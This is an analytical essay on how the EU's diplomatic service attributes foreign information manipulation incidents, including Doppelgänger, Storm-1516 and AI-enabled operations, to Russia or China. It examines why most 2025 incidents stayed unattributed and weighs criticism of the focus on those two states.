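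If all three connections hold, the website fits the definition of a state-linked channel and counts as attributed to Russia. If only the first holds, analysts would know that the website belongs to a pro-Russian operation but not who runs it, so its category would be "state-aligned".

The same conclusion may not apply to the accounts that spread its articles. SDA may own Doppelgänger's amplifier accounts on X or rent them from a supplier that also works for others. If it rents them, SDA is a proven customer, but the accounts do not necessarily have a lasting tie to the Russian state. The Matrix gives each channel one category, which suits a newspaper's website better than an account for hire.

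Doppelgänger also shows that a channel's position on the network map does not reliably indicate who controls it. The EEAS knows who operates Doppelgänger and RRN, but the two form a largely isolated cluster with no direct interaction with other sets. Storm-1516, which the EEAS does not attribute, connects the central Russian outlets with channels aimed at Moldova and Armenia. Joint appearances in incidents may reveal coordination, but the evidence against SDA must come from other sources.

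Connecting a domain to SDA is an example of *technical attribution*, in which analysts use evidence to identify the likely operator. *Political attribution* is a government's decision to blame an actor publicly, which may lead to sanctions. A government can have convincing evidence and still stay silent, for example to protect an informant or avoid a diplomatic dispute.

Sanctions are a political and administrative measure, as the EEAS points out, so a listing is not a criminal conviction. A listing also may not end the operation. EU DisinfoLab found that SDA could still use EU-based services despite the asset freeze, partly because it worked through proxies and enforcement was fragmented.

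### From channels to an incident

The average incident in 2025 involved at least 19 channels (10,500 channels divided by 540 incidents), and more if some channels appeared in several incidents. Incidents that mix attributed and unattributed channels must therefore be common. The EEAS describes state-aligned accounts that consistently appear alongside known Russian outlets. Neither the third nor the fourth report explains how analysts attribute a mixed incident to a state.

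The pilot's selection filter comes closest to an attribution rule. It required Russian or Chinese channels to have played a significant role in an incident, which indicates whose channels took part but not who started the incident. The word "significant" also leaves room for judgment.

In the second report's example, established sites pick up a forged document only at the end of the chain. If one of those sites belonged to a state broadcaster, the attributed channel would have been the last to join. The broadcaster may have planned the whole chain or picked up a story it liked.

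The next table applies three possible rules to four invented incidents. None of them is an official EEAS rule.

| Invented incident | Attribute to the state of the first publisher | Attribute if any channel is attributed | Attribute if most channels belong to one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's foreign intelligence service publishes a false claim, then TASS and 30 state-aligned accounts spread it | Russia | Russia | Unattributed |
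| An anonymous Telegram channel posts a forged letter, 15 state-aligned accounts share it, and RT reports on it | Unattributed | Russia | Unattributed |
| A Paperwall website translates a false report from a Russian state-controlled outlet, and ten China-aligned accounts share it | Russia | Russia | Unattributed |
| A Russia-aligned website invents a story, which CGTN and a Chinese embassy repost | Unattributed | China | China |

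Depending on the rule, analysts would attribute two, four or one of these incidents. Under two of the rules, they would attribute the last incident to China, although the story came from a website aligned with Russia. Analysts could also start from the IMS and attribute every Doppelgänger incident to Russia, even if no official or state-controlled channel took part. That would be sensible, but the result would depend on how well they had grouped the incidents.

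The EEAS probably now puts joint Russian and Chinese incidents in a separate category, whereas in the pilot it counted them for both countries. It prints the counts 157, 31, 4 and 348 with its chart of attribution, and they add up to 540. The counts 157, 31 and 348 match the shares for Russia, China and unattributed incidents, so the other 4 are probably the rare cases in which Russian and Chinese networks worked together. The EEAS attributes 6% of incidents to China in one place but calls them "connected to" China in another, which could mean a much weaker link.

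Attribution can also become circular. Analysts may classify a website as state-aligned because it often appears in incidents with Russian outlets. When the website later appears in a new incident, they may treat its presence as a sign of Russian coordination, which strengthens its classification. To avoid this, they would need evidence about the website from outside the incident, such as its registration or funding. The EEAS does not describe such a safeguard.

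NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) develops the 2022 framework further and tests it on Russian campaigns aimed at audiences in Ukraine and neighbouring regions, mainly with data from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications. It covers much the same kinds of evidence as the EEAS's method, but adds confidence levels and a spectrum of state responsibility, on which, for example, a state that orders an operation bears more responsibility than one that encourages it.

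For mixed incidents, the EEAS could record both what each state did and how confident it is in that finding. For the invented story that CGTN reposted, analysts could record with high confidence that Chinese state media amplified it, and with low confidence that a Russian agency had ordered it. The Matrix records how close a channel is to a state, but not what the state did in a given incident. The EEAS publishes no confidence level for its attributions to Russia and China, so an incident backed by a documented order could get the same label as one backed by a plausible combination of clues.

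## Why did 65% of the 2025 incidents stay unattributed?

The EEAS attributed 188 of the 540 incidents in 2025 to either Russia or China and left 348 without a named state. The other four probably involved networks from both countries.

| Attribution | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 29.1% |
| China | 31 | 5.7% |
| Both (probably) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Unattributed | 348 | 64.4% |

The unattributed share would normally round to 64%. The EEAS probably got 65% by subtracting the rounded shares for Russia and China from 100%, which counts the four joint incidents as unattributed.

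The EEAS says that the unattributed incidents show signs of coordination with assets linked to Russian or Chinese infrastructure, and that the channels involved hide their operators and funding. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine writes that in 65% of cases the exact source "could not be established". That is a reasonable paraphrase, but it implies that a lack of evidence was the only obstacle. The EEAS's wording, that the incidents "remain unattributed", would also fit a case in which analysts had a good idea of the source but did not name it.

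The signs of coordination are less informative than they seem, because EEAS analysts start from known Russian and Chinese channels. An incident almost has to have some connection to one of the two countries to enter the sample. The EEAS also does not say which signs it found in which incidents.

### Unattributed by definition

The coding scheme partly explains the 65%. The Exposure Matrix classifies every state-aligned channel as unattributed, so an incident spread only by such channels can't be tied to a state through them. Analysts could still attribute the incident if they recognised it as part of an operation whose operator is known, such as Doppelgänger.

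This explanation is correct but incomplete. Analysts classify a channel as state-aligned because they lack proof of who controls it, and we still need to know why they lack that proof.

The definition also affects channels more than incidents. On the network map in the fourth report, 91% of the channels are unattributed, compared with 64% of the incidents. A few attributed channels can account for many attributed incidents, because a broadcaster such as RT can take part in dozens of incidents, while a fake account may appear in only a few before the platform deletes it.

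The unattributed share of channels rose from 76.5% in the third report's map to 91% in the fourth's. The two maps cover different samples, and a second chart in the fourth report gives 86%, so the increase may not reflect a large shift towards covert channels. The numbers of channels below are calculated from the shares.

| | Third report, map | Fourth report, map | Fourth report, iceberg chart |
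|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the sample | 2,055 | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| Unattributed share | 76.5% | 91% | 86% |
| Unattributed channels | About 1,570 | About 2,730 | About 2,580 |
| Attributed channels | About 480 | About 270 | About 420 |

The larger sample could explain much of the change. If the EEAS had added 945 less active channels, all unattributed, to the 2,055 in the earlier map, the unattributed share would have risen to 84% without any change in how states operate. That is close to the 86% in the iceberg chart. The map's 91% is further from 84%, perhaps because the map also includes the state-linked channels. These figures are therefore poor evidence that operators shifted to covert channels, though they may well have done so.

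### Storm-1516 and Overload

The EEAS describes Storm-1516 and Operation Overload as "non-attributed" but Russia-aligned. Its analysts can tell which videos belong to each operation, and a chart in the fourth report shows monthly content "attributed to" the two. But the EEAS has not attributed either operation to a state.

For Storm-1516, a good deal of evidence about the people involved is public. In October 2024, The Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents about John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, by the open-source investigation group gnidaproject, summarises the newspaper's findings. Valery Korovin, director of the Moscow think tank Center for Geopolitical Expertise, subsidised and directed Dougan's work. Yury Khoroshenky, who was the liaison to both men from Russia's military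 intelligence service, the GRU, paid Dougan directly.

The investigators admit they were very sceptical about the role of Korovin and his centre until the newspaper published its findings. They had been studying the operation closely but could not tell from its websites and posts who was paying for it. Only leaked internal documents revealed this, and analysts cannot count on getting them.

The French agency VIGINUM published its own findings in May 2025, linking Storm-1516 to Dougan and to people from the circles of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, and the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin. It is more careful about Khoroshenky, whom others have publicly accused of financing and coordinating the operation, and calls him a potential officer of the GRU's Unit 29155. VIGINUM concludes that Storm-1516 meets the criteria of foreign digital interference. This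 French legal category also covers foreign non-state groups, so the conclusion alone is not an attribution to the Russian government.

In its full report, which analyses 77 operations up to 5 March 2025, VIGINUM calls Storm-1516 a "Russian" information manipulation set (IMS). The EEAS shares the IMS framework but uses the weaker term "Russia-aligned" for the same operation.

Governments have gone further. The US Treasury sanctioned Korovin and his centre in December 2024 and said that the GRU had directed and funded their work. A year later, Germany's foreign ministry publicly blamed Russia for Storm-1516. The EU has sanctioned Dougan for FIMI activities. The EEAS notes that several people and companies on the EU's sanctions lists are directly linked to the operations it analyses, including the Social Design Agency, which it names as an operator of Doppelgänger. The EEAS does not explicitly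 connect Dougan to Storm-1516, but the link is obvious.

The member states unanimously agreed to freeze the assets of Dougan, whom VIGINUM connects to Storm-1516, while the EEAS still calls the operation unattributed. These positions are compatible because the Council needed evidence only of what Dougan had done to sanction him. Before attributing Storm-1516 to Russia, the EEAS would also need to show that the whole operation worked for the state, including the influencers and outside contributors it took on in 2025. Still, the public evidence seems to give some indication of who is responsible.

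A lack of evidence is a convincing explanation for why Overload stayed unattributed, but a much less convincing one for Storm-1516. The EEAS describes Overload's accounts, targets and daily output in detail but names no person or company behind it. VIGINUM called it a "pro-Russian" campaign in the title of its 2024 report, a weaker label than the one it gave Storm-1516.

The EEAS also uses its own label inconsistently. In its chapter on elections, it lists information manipulation sets (IMS) as part of the media infrastructure that Russia mobilised. After describing how Storm-1516 and Overload shifted their focus from Moldova to Armenia, it predicts what "Russian IMS" will do before the Armenian election. Readers could easily conclude that the EEAS had attributed both operations to Russia.

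### Would more platform data help?

The EEAS criticises most major platforms for restricting access to data, which it says makes the scale of manipulation harder to measure. Identifying an operator, however, requires a different kind of data.

Researchers with good access to a platform can often use posts, posting times and reposts to show that accounts act together, but not who logs in to them or who funds them. The EEAS recorded 88% of its material on X, where it says researchers can get data more easily than elsewhere, yet most incidents stayed unattributed. Similar access to TikTok or Facebook would help analysts find more accounts, and possibly more incidents they could not attribute.

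Platforms hold more revealing records, such as IP addresses, but even these may not be enough to show that a state was responsible. For the two African campaigns that Meta disrupted in 2025, the published conclusion was that local people had probably worked for "Russia-based actors", a term that could refer to either a Russian businessman or a Russian ministry.

An account's registration details may also lead to a supplier instead of the operator. In an investigation called SIMCARTEL, European police arrested seven people in 2025 and dismantled a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts. The EEAS does not connect this network to any particular influence operation. But if an operator used such a service, the platform would see a phone number that belonged to the supplier, and investigators would need the supplier's customer records to trace the account any further.

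### Contractors and rented accounts

The EEAS describes "FIMI-as-a-service", a business in which states plan and finance operations and subcontract the work to companies. This lets the states plausibly deny involvement.

Outsourced operations can still be attributed. The EEAS names the contractor behind Doppelgänger, the Social Design Agency. Contractors send invoices and have to convince their customers that the work was worth the money, which creates documents that someone can leak or seize. A small team inside an intelligence service might leave fewer traces outside it. Outsourcing probably delays attribution more often than it prevents it, and the delay can be long if nobody at the company talks.

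Long chains of intermediaries make attribution even harder. The influencers who promote Storm-1516 videos may know only the person who pays them, and others who spread the stories are not paid. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516*, Western politicians, especially on the far right, have recirculated some of the operation's stories, either unwittingly or because the stories suited them. An analyst who looked only at the accounts with the most views might find a member of parliament with no connection to Russia.

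Rented amplification is the clearest case in which the visible accounts do not identify a state. One network of fake accounts on X boosted both Russia-aligned Overload and China-aligned Spamouflage, which the EEAS says was unusual for both operations. Overload's posts get almost all their reposts from its own "amplifier" accounts, and Spamouflage's posts get limited engagement, mainly from other Spamouflage accounts. The EEAS found no other evidence that outside accounts systematically boosted either operation. It concludes that different customers can hire the same network.

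A commercial supplier is a simpler explanation than the other possible ones, because it does not require Russian and Chinese operators to know about each other. One alternative is that one of the operations owns the network and boosts the other's posts as camouflage.

Suppose the network has boosted 100 posts, 60 from Overload and 40 from Spamouflage, and then promotes a video from an unknown source. An analyst with no other information could estimate a 60% chance that the video came from Overload, but that would be too high if the network has a third customer. To attribute the video, the analyst would have to look at the video itself, the website that hosts it or the first account that posted it.

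The same problem affects the "signs of coordination" in the 348 unattributed incidents. If a rented network shares an anonymous video one day and an Overload video the next, the anonymous video becomes linked to a Russia-aligned operation. That link may show only that two customers used the same supplier. It is unknown how many of the 348 incidents depend on such links.

### Is the obstacle political?

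The EEAS may sometimes know more than it is willing to say, because it is a diplomatic service and attribution is also a political decision, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 348 unattributed incidents. The EEAS already blames Russia for 157 incidents in the same report and accuses the Kremlin of using FIMI as a core instrument of state power, so raising the number to 200 would hardly change relations with Moscow.

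The EEAS also names organisations when it has the evidence. In 2025, it published a joint report with VIGINUM and the British foreign ministry on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. It also openly traces the Falsos Amigos network to a Chinese state-owned company, although China might be a more delicate case because the EU trades so much with it.

Politics could affect the attribution of whole operations more than that of single incidents. If the EEAS attributed Storm-1516 to the GRU, it would be accusing a specific part of the Russian state of interfering in several member states' elections. Those governments might want to decide for themselves when to make such an accusation, as Germany did.

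A cybersecurity case shows that governments can treat blaming an organisation and sanctioning it as separate decisions. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that Western officials blamed the 16th Center of the FSB, Russia's security service, for directing several hacking groups, including Turla. The EU sanctioned nine individuals and four entities linked to the campaign but did not include the 16th Center among them. The EU did roughly the reverse with Storm-1516, when it sanctioned Dougan without attributing the operation.

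Some incidents may need more time to attribute. The International Center for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, counts hostile operations in Europe only when it can confidently attribute them to Moscow. It therefore often adds cases after a significant delay, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Under a similar rule, the EEAS would have reported at most 192 incidents for 2025.

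The EEAS published its report in March 2026, so its analysts had little more than two months to investigate an incident from late December. If time was a major obstacle, the share of incidents they attributed should be higher for early 2025 than for the end of the year. The EEAS could check this easily, but it gives no monthly breakdown and does not say whether it updates old records when new evidence appears.

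### Why the 65% cannot be divided among the causes

The published data do not allow a breakdown of the 348 unattributed incidents by cause, such as rented accounts or missing documents. The EEAS gives the number of videos for Overload and of websites for Storm-1516, but does not say how many of the 540 incidents each one caused.

Of the 86 operations in ENISA's data, 18 belonged to Overload and five to Storm-1516. At the same rates, they would account for about 113 and 31 of the 540 incidents. If all of those are currently unattributed, attributing Storm-1516 to Russia would lower the unattributed share from 64% to 59%, and attributing both would lower it to 38%. These estimates are rough, and the real effect could be quite different, because ENISA looked only at operations targeting EU and national institutions.

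Even complete counts per operation would not show how many incidents each cause explains, because the causes overlap. For example, a rented network might promote an Overload video on X. All the channels are state-aligned, the public data do not show who controls the accounts, the network has several customers and nobody has identified Overload's operator. Assigning this incident to one of the four causes would be arbitrary. It would be more useful to record what evidence is missing, such as proof of who owns the website or that the owner works for a state.

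### The case for caution and its cost

The EEAS has good reasons not to guess. If it attributed all 348 incidents to the more likely state and was right 90% of the time, it would still make about 35 false accusations. Some could affect people who run a small website and sincerely share the Kremlin's views. Russia could also use a single proven mistake to cast doubt on the other attributions, including those with excellent evidence.

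Attributing more incidents to "Russia" would not make them easier to punish, although the difficulty of punishing anonymous operations is the main argument against so much caution. The Council needs the name of a person, company or agency whose assets it can freeze. As in Dougan's case, it can act on such a name while the operation remains unattributed.

Other measures depend less on attribution. A platform can remove a network of fake accounts for breaking its rules without knowing who runs it. Police need a suspect and an offence, but they do not have to prove that a foreign government gave the order.

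Cautious attribution probably does the most harm to deterrence. The EEAS warns that hostile actions risk becoming normal if they have no consequences. A government that sees its contractors' work listed as unattributed year after year has little reason to stop paying them. A Storm-1516 video gets the same label as a forged letter from a Telegram channel whose owner nobody has been able to trace. The EEAS could reduce this harm without lowering its standard of proof by separating incidents with a strong suspect from those with none.

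## Can the figures show which states are behind AI-enabled incidents?

The EEAS sorts its 540 incidents by whether they involved AI and by whether it could attribute them to a state. It gives the totals for each, but not how many of the 147 AI-enabled incidents it attributed to Russia or China, even though it says that actors from both countries "have fully embedded AI tools" in their operations.

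### What the totals allow

Of the 540 incidents, 147 involved AI, and the EEAS attributed 192 to Russia, China or probably both. The number of AI-enabled incidents attributed to a named state could be anything from 0 to 147. The two groups add up to less than 540, so they may not overlap at all, but all 147 AI-enabled incidents could also be among the 192.

| Attribution | Incidents | Fewest AI-enabled | Most AI-enabled | If AI use were spread evenly |
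|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 0 | 147 | 43 |
| China | 31 | 0 | 31 | 8 |
| Both (probably) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Unattributed | 348 | 0 | 147 | 95 |

The last column applies the overall AI share of 27.2% to every group. The resulting figures are only a benchmark, because the totals provide no evidence that all groups used AI equally often.

Even if all 147 AI-enabled incidents were among the 192 attributed ones, 45 attributed incidents (23%) would have no recorded AI use. "Fully embedded" can therefore only mean that AI has become a routine tool for these actors, which is plausible but hard to test with a count.

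### The FIMI Explorer and the case studies

The FIMI Explorer, the online version of the network map, might offer a count of AI-enabled incidents by state, but two descriptions of it don't mention a filter for AI techniques. The EEAS describes it as a way to navigate the main networks and see how channels are connected. According to EUvsDisinfo, it has three layers, for threat actors, information manipulation sets and targets.

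The map also shows about 3,000 channels, and counts of channels can't be converted into counts of incidents. If RT shared one video with a cloned voice and fifty ordinary articles, it would still count as one Russian channel. The annexes of the fourth report don't help either, since they cover sanctions, law enforcement and digital regulation. The EEAS could probably count AI-enabled incidents by threat actor in minutes, because its data format can store both the techniques and the threat actor for each incident.

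The case studies do name operations that use AI. The last column of the next table is inferred from how the EEAS describes each operator.

| Operation | Operator, according to the EEAS | Likely group in the attribution count |
|---|---|---|
| RRN/Media Brands | Social Design Agency, under EU sanctions | Russia |
| Falsos Amigos | Linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | China |
| Overload | Non-attributed, Russia-aligned | Unattributed |
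| Storm-1516 | Non-attributed, Russia-aligned | Unattributed |
| Spamouflage | Chinese-aligned | Unattributed |
| Paperwall | Chinese state-aligned | Unattributed |

Four of the six operations probably belong to the unattributed group, although Paperwall's translations are a doubtful case of AI use. The chapter on AI therefore uses "Russian" and "Chinese" more broadly than the attribution figures do. It gives Overload as an example of Russian AI use, but Overload's incidents are probably not part of Russia's 29%.

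The cases also make both ends of the range, 0 and 147, very unlikely. RRN published many AI-generated articles, so analysts probably attributed at least a few AI-enabled incidents to Russia. All 147 could have a named state only if analysts recorded no AI use in any unattributed incident involving Overload or Storm-1516, the two operations that the EEAS cites for voice cloning.

By a rough estimate from ENISA's data, explained in the previous section, Overload accounts for about 113 of the 540 incidents and Storm-1516 for about 31. If analysts recorded AI in half of these, the two operations alone would account for 72 unattributed AI-enabled incidents, or almost half of the 147. The EEAS may well have attributed AI-enabled incidents less often than other incidents.

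The case studies can't provide a more precise number, because the EEAS chose them as illustrations and does not say how many incidents each operation caused. It charts the monthly output of Overload and Storm-1516, but it counts pieces of content rather than incidents and groups them by target (Moldova, Armenia and others). To work out from these operations how many AI-enabled incidents each state was behind, a researcher would need the number of such incidents in each operation.

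The EEAS comes closest to saying which states are behind AI-enabled incidents in *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a study it wrote with Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a government body. The study appeared three months after the fourth report and covers around 80 incidents related to Ukraine's accession to the EU, from January 2025 to May 2026. In its part of the study, the EEAS writes that AI use was "largely identified in activities attributed to Russian IMSs".

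This finding comes without a number, so it does not supply the missing result. The EEAS also names Overload as an example, so "attributed to Russian IMSs" evidently does not mean attributed to the Russian state. The study is about Russian operations, so it cannot show whether Russia uses AI more than China does.

In its own part, the CCD calls the distinction between state-linked and state-aligned actors "analytical rather than absolute", because these actors share platforms and audiences and repeat each other's messages. In the EEAS's yearly count, whether a channel is attributed depends on this distinction. Two teams that drew the line differently could get different cross-counts from the same incidents.

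### What Russia's 29% means

The EEAS attributed 29% of all incidents to Russia. Of the incidents it attributed to any state, Russia's share was 82%.

| | Incidents | Share of all 540 | Share of the 192 attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 29.1% | 81.8% |
| China | 31 | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| Both (probably) | 4 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Both percentages are correct, but neither estimates Russia's true share of the incidents. That share could be anywhere from about 29%, if Russia caused none of the unattributed incidents, to about 94%, if it caused all of them. For China, the range is 6% to 70%. The upper end is hard to believe because many of the most active unattributed operations promote Russian interests, but the totals alone do not rule it out.

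The 82% would be a good estimate only if analysts could attribute Russian and Chinese incidents equally easily. Suppose two states each run 100 operations. The first uses its own broadcasters in 60 and the second in 20, and analysts attribute only those 80. The first state would then have 75% of the attributed cases, although both were equally active.

Several reports present Russia's 29% share of all incidents as a share of attributed incidents. UNITED24 Media writes that "among attributed cases, 29% were linked to Russia and 6% to China", which would leave 65% of the attributed cases without a state. The article's chart caption gives the figures correctly. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* also calls the 29% a share of "the attributable incidents". Applying that percentage to the 192 attributed incidents would give about 56 Russian cases instead of 157.

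The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine correctly bases the state shares on all 540 incidents, but it mistakenly counts all of those incidents as AI-enabled. This would make Russia responsible for 157 AI-enabled incidents, ten more than the EEAS recorded for all actors combined.

### Competing claims to the unattributed incidents

Because the EEAS has not published a list of the 348 unattributed incidents, commentators can easily attribute them to the state that worries them most. *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes the CCD as saying that a substantial part of this "gray area" may belong to Russian networks, a remark the CCD attributes to the EEAS. The guess is reasonable, but the EEAS wrote of links to Russian *or Chinese* infrastructure, and the article leaves out China.

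China Observers, by contrast, suggests that the figures may understate China's activity, because more than 90% of the mapped channels operate covertly. But covert channels hide Russian operations too, so the argument holds only if China conceals a larger share of its activity than Russia does, and the EEAS data can't show that.

Compossible's *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* (2026) makes a third claim, attributing a "significant portion" of the 65% to Israeli actors and to supporters of US President Donald Trump's MAGA movement. This advocacy document was prepared with the help of several AI tools and calls for an independent ombudsman to investigate foreign interference. A political blog published it on the same day as the fourth EEAS report.

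This claim conflicts with the document's main accusation, that the EEAS leaves out American and Israeli operations for political reasons. If the EEAS left them out, they are not among the 540 incidents and can't explain why 348 of those are unattributed. Some could still have entered the sample if Russian channels such as RT amplified them, but without a list of incidents, Compossible cannot show that this happened.

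### Why the shares cannot rank states

The accusation of selective monitoring is much stronger than the claim about the 65%. The EEAS writes on its web page *The threat landscape* that its monitoring reflects its external mandate and that it focuses "in particular on Russia and China".

Analysts start from known Russian and Chinese channels, so a third country could run 200 operations through accounts unconnected to those channels and still have a 0% share in the EEAS data. Russia's 29% and China's 6% therefore can't show that they are the world's two most active states, or that Russia is five times as active as China. The gap between Russia and China also depends on how much effort analysts put into each country, which the EEAS does not report.

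The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial compilation of 214 operations that Meta identified between April 2018 and the end of 2025, lists 58 countries of origin, many more than the EEAS reports do. One reason is that Meta can search its own platforms for fake accounts without first choosing a country. The comparison is rough, because the compilation covers almost eight years and appears to include domestic operations, which the EEAS would not count.

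The EEAS knows of actors other than Russia and China. In its report on its 2025 activities, it mentions a G7 statement on repression abroad and other hostile activities by Iran, and describes "diverse actors" who spread manipulated content in the Middle East and North Africa. But the chapter on threats has separate sections only for Russia and China.

### Criticism of the focus on Russia and China

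Three political scientists at Spanish universities, Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García (2025), argue in *The EU's FIMI Turn* that the EEAS presents FIMI as a general concept but applies it only to two rivals that it already presumes intend to manipulate. They call this a "central paradox" and consider the reasoning circular, because if Russia always intends to manipulate, anything a Russian source publishes is FIMI, whatever its content. They do not dispute that Russia uses information as a weapon.

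They also explain why the focus suits the EEAS. Fighting disinformation at home is politically risky, because politicians are a major source of it and any government that acts can look partisan. In Spain, a conservative government backed a parliamentary working group on disinformation in 2018. A year later, the same party, in opposition, attacked a socialist government's election-security network as a "Ministry of Truth". By concentrating on foreign rivals, the EEAS can avoid such disputes and stay within its mandate.

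The charge of circularity is less convincing for covert operations. If hundreds of fake accounts share a video within the same minute, analysts can recognise the manipulation without knowing which state is behind it. The charge is more serious for open statements. In 2025, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, published false or unsubstantiated claims about EU and NATO plots in Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and other channels amplified them. Analysts are judging behaviour if they count such a case because fake accounts spread the claim, but their reasoning is circular if they count it because they assume that the SVR always intends to deceive. The EEAS does not publish its reasoning for individual incidents, so outsiders can't tell which reason analysts used.

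American cases raise the same question. Proto and colleagues ask whether the EU would treat Elon Musk's support for the far-right party AfD before Germany's 2025 election as FIMI. Compossible adds the case of Kristi Noem, then US Secretary of Homeland Security. At a conservative conference in Poland five days before the run-off in the country's 2025 presidential election, she urged Poles to "elect the right leader".

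Musk and Noem spoke under their own names, though many Europeans may consider both interventions improper. An open endorsement probably doesn't meet the definition of FIMI, which requires manipulative behaviour. A secret change to X's algorithm to favour one party would come much closer. Compossible assigns DISARM codes to both cases and concludes that they fit the same data models as Russian operations. This proves little, because many ordinary campaign activities also match DISARM codes, and an analyst still has to show deception.

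The critics offer little evidence that the EEAS overlooked many *AI-enabled* operations by other states. Compossible's executive summary describes two AI operations: a Polish campaign with AI-generated personas, for which it names no state, and CopyCop, which the EEAS already covers as Storm-1516.

Even if the method itself is neutral, as one reply to the critics holds, it does not produce a neutral sample if analysts use it mainly on two countries. Compossible quotes a 2022 EEAS report that calls the method "actor-agnostic" and says it works for any source of FIMI. The Exposure Matrix supports this, since its four categories would fit an American or Iranian outlet as well as a Russian one. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) extends the concept of FIMI further, to private contractors, ideological communities and people who manipulate for money.

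The EEAS can also point out that EU leaders explicitly asked it in 2015 to respond to Russian disinformation, and that its limited staff forces it to set priorities. Proto and colleagues acknowledge that its focus matches this mandate and the EU's wider geopolitical concerns. This is a good reason to monitor Russia and China more closely than other countries, but not to treat the resulting shares as a ranking of states.

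The EEAS discloses that its sample is selective and not representative, but the fourth report does not repeat next to the attribution chart that monitoring concentrates on Russia and China. The chart shows only those two states and a large unattributed remainder. If the EEAS added a line for other states and listed which ones it had monitored, readers could tell whether analysts had found no operations by those states or had not looked for any.
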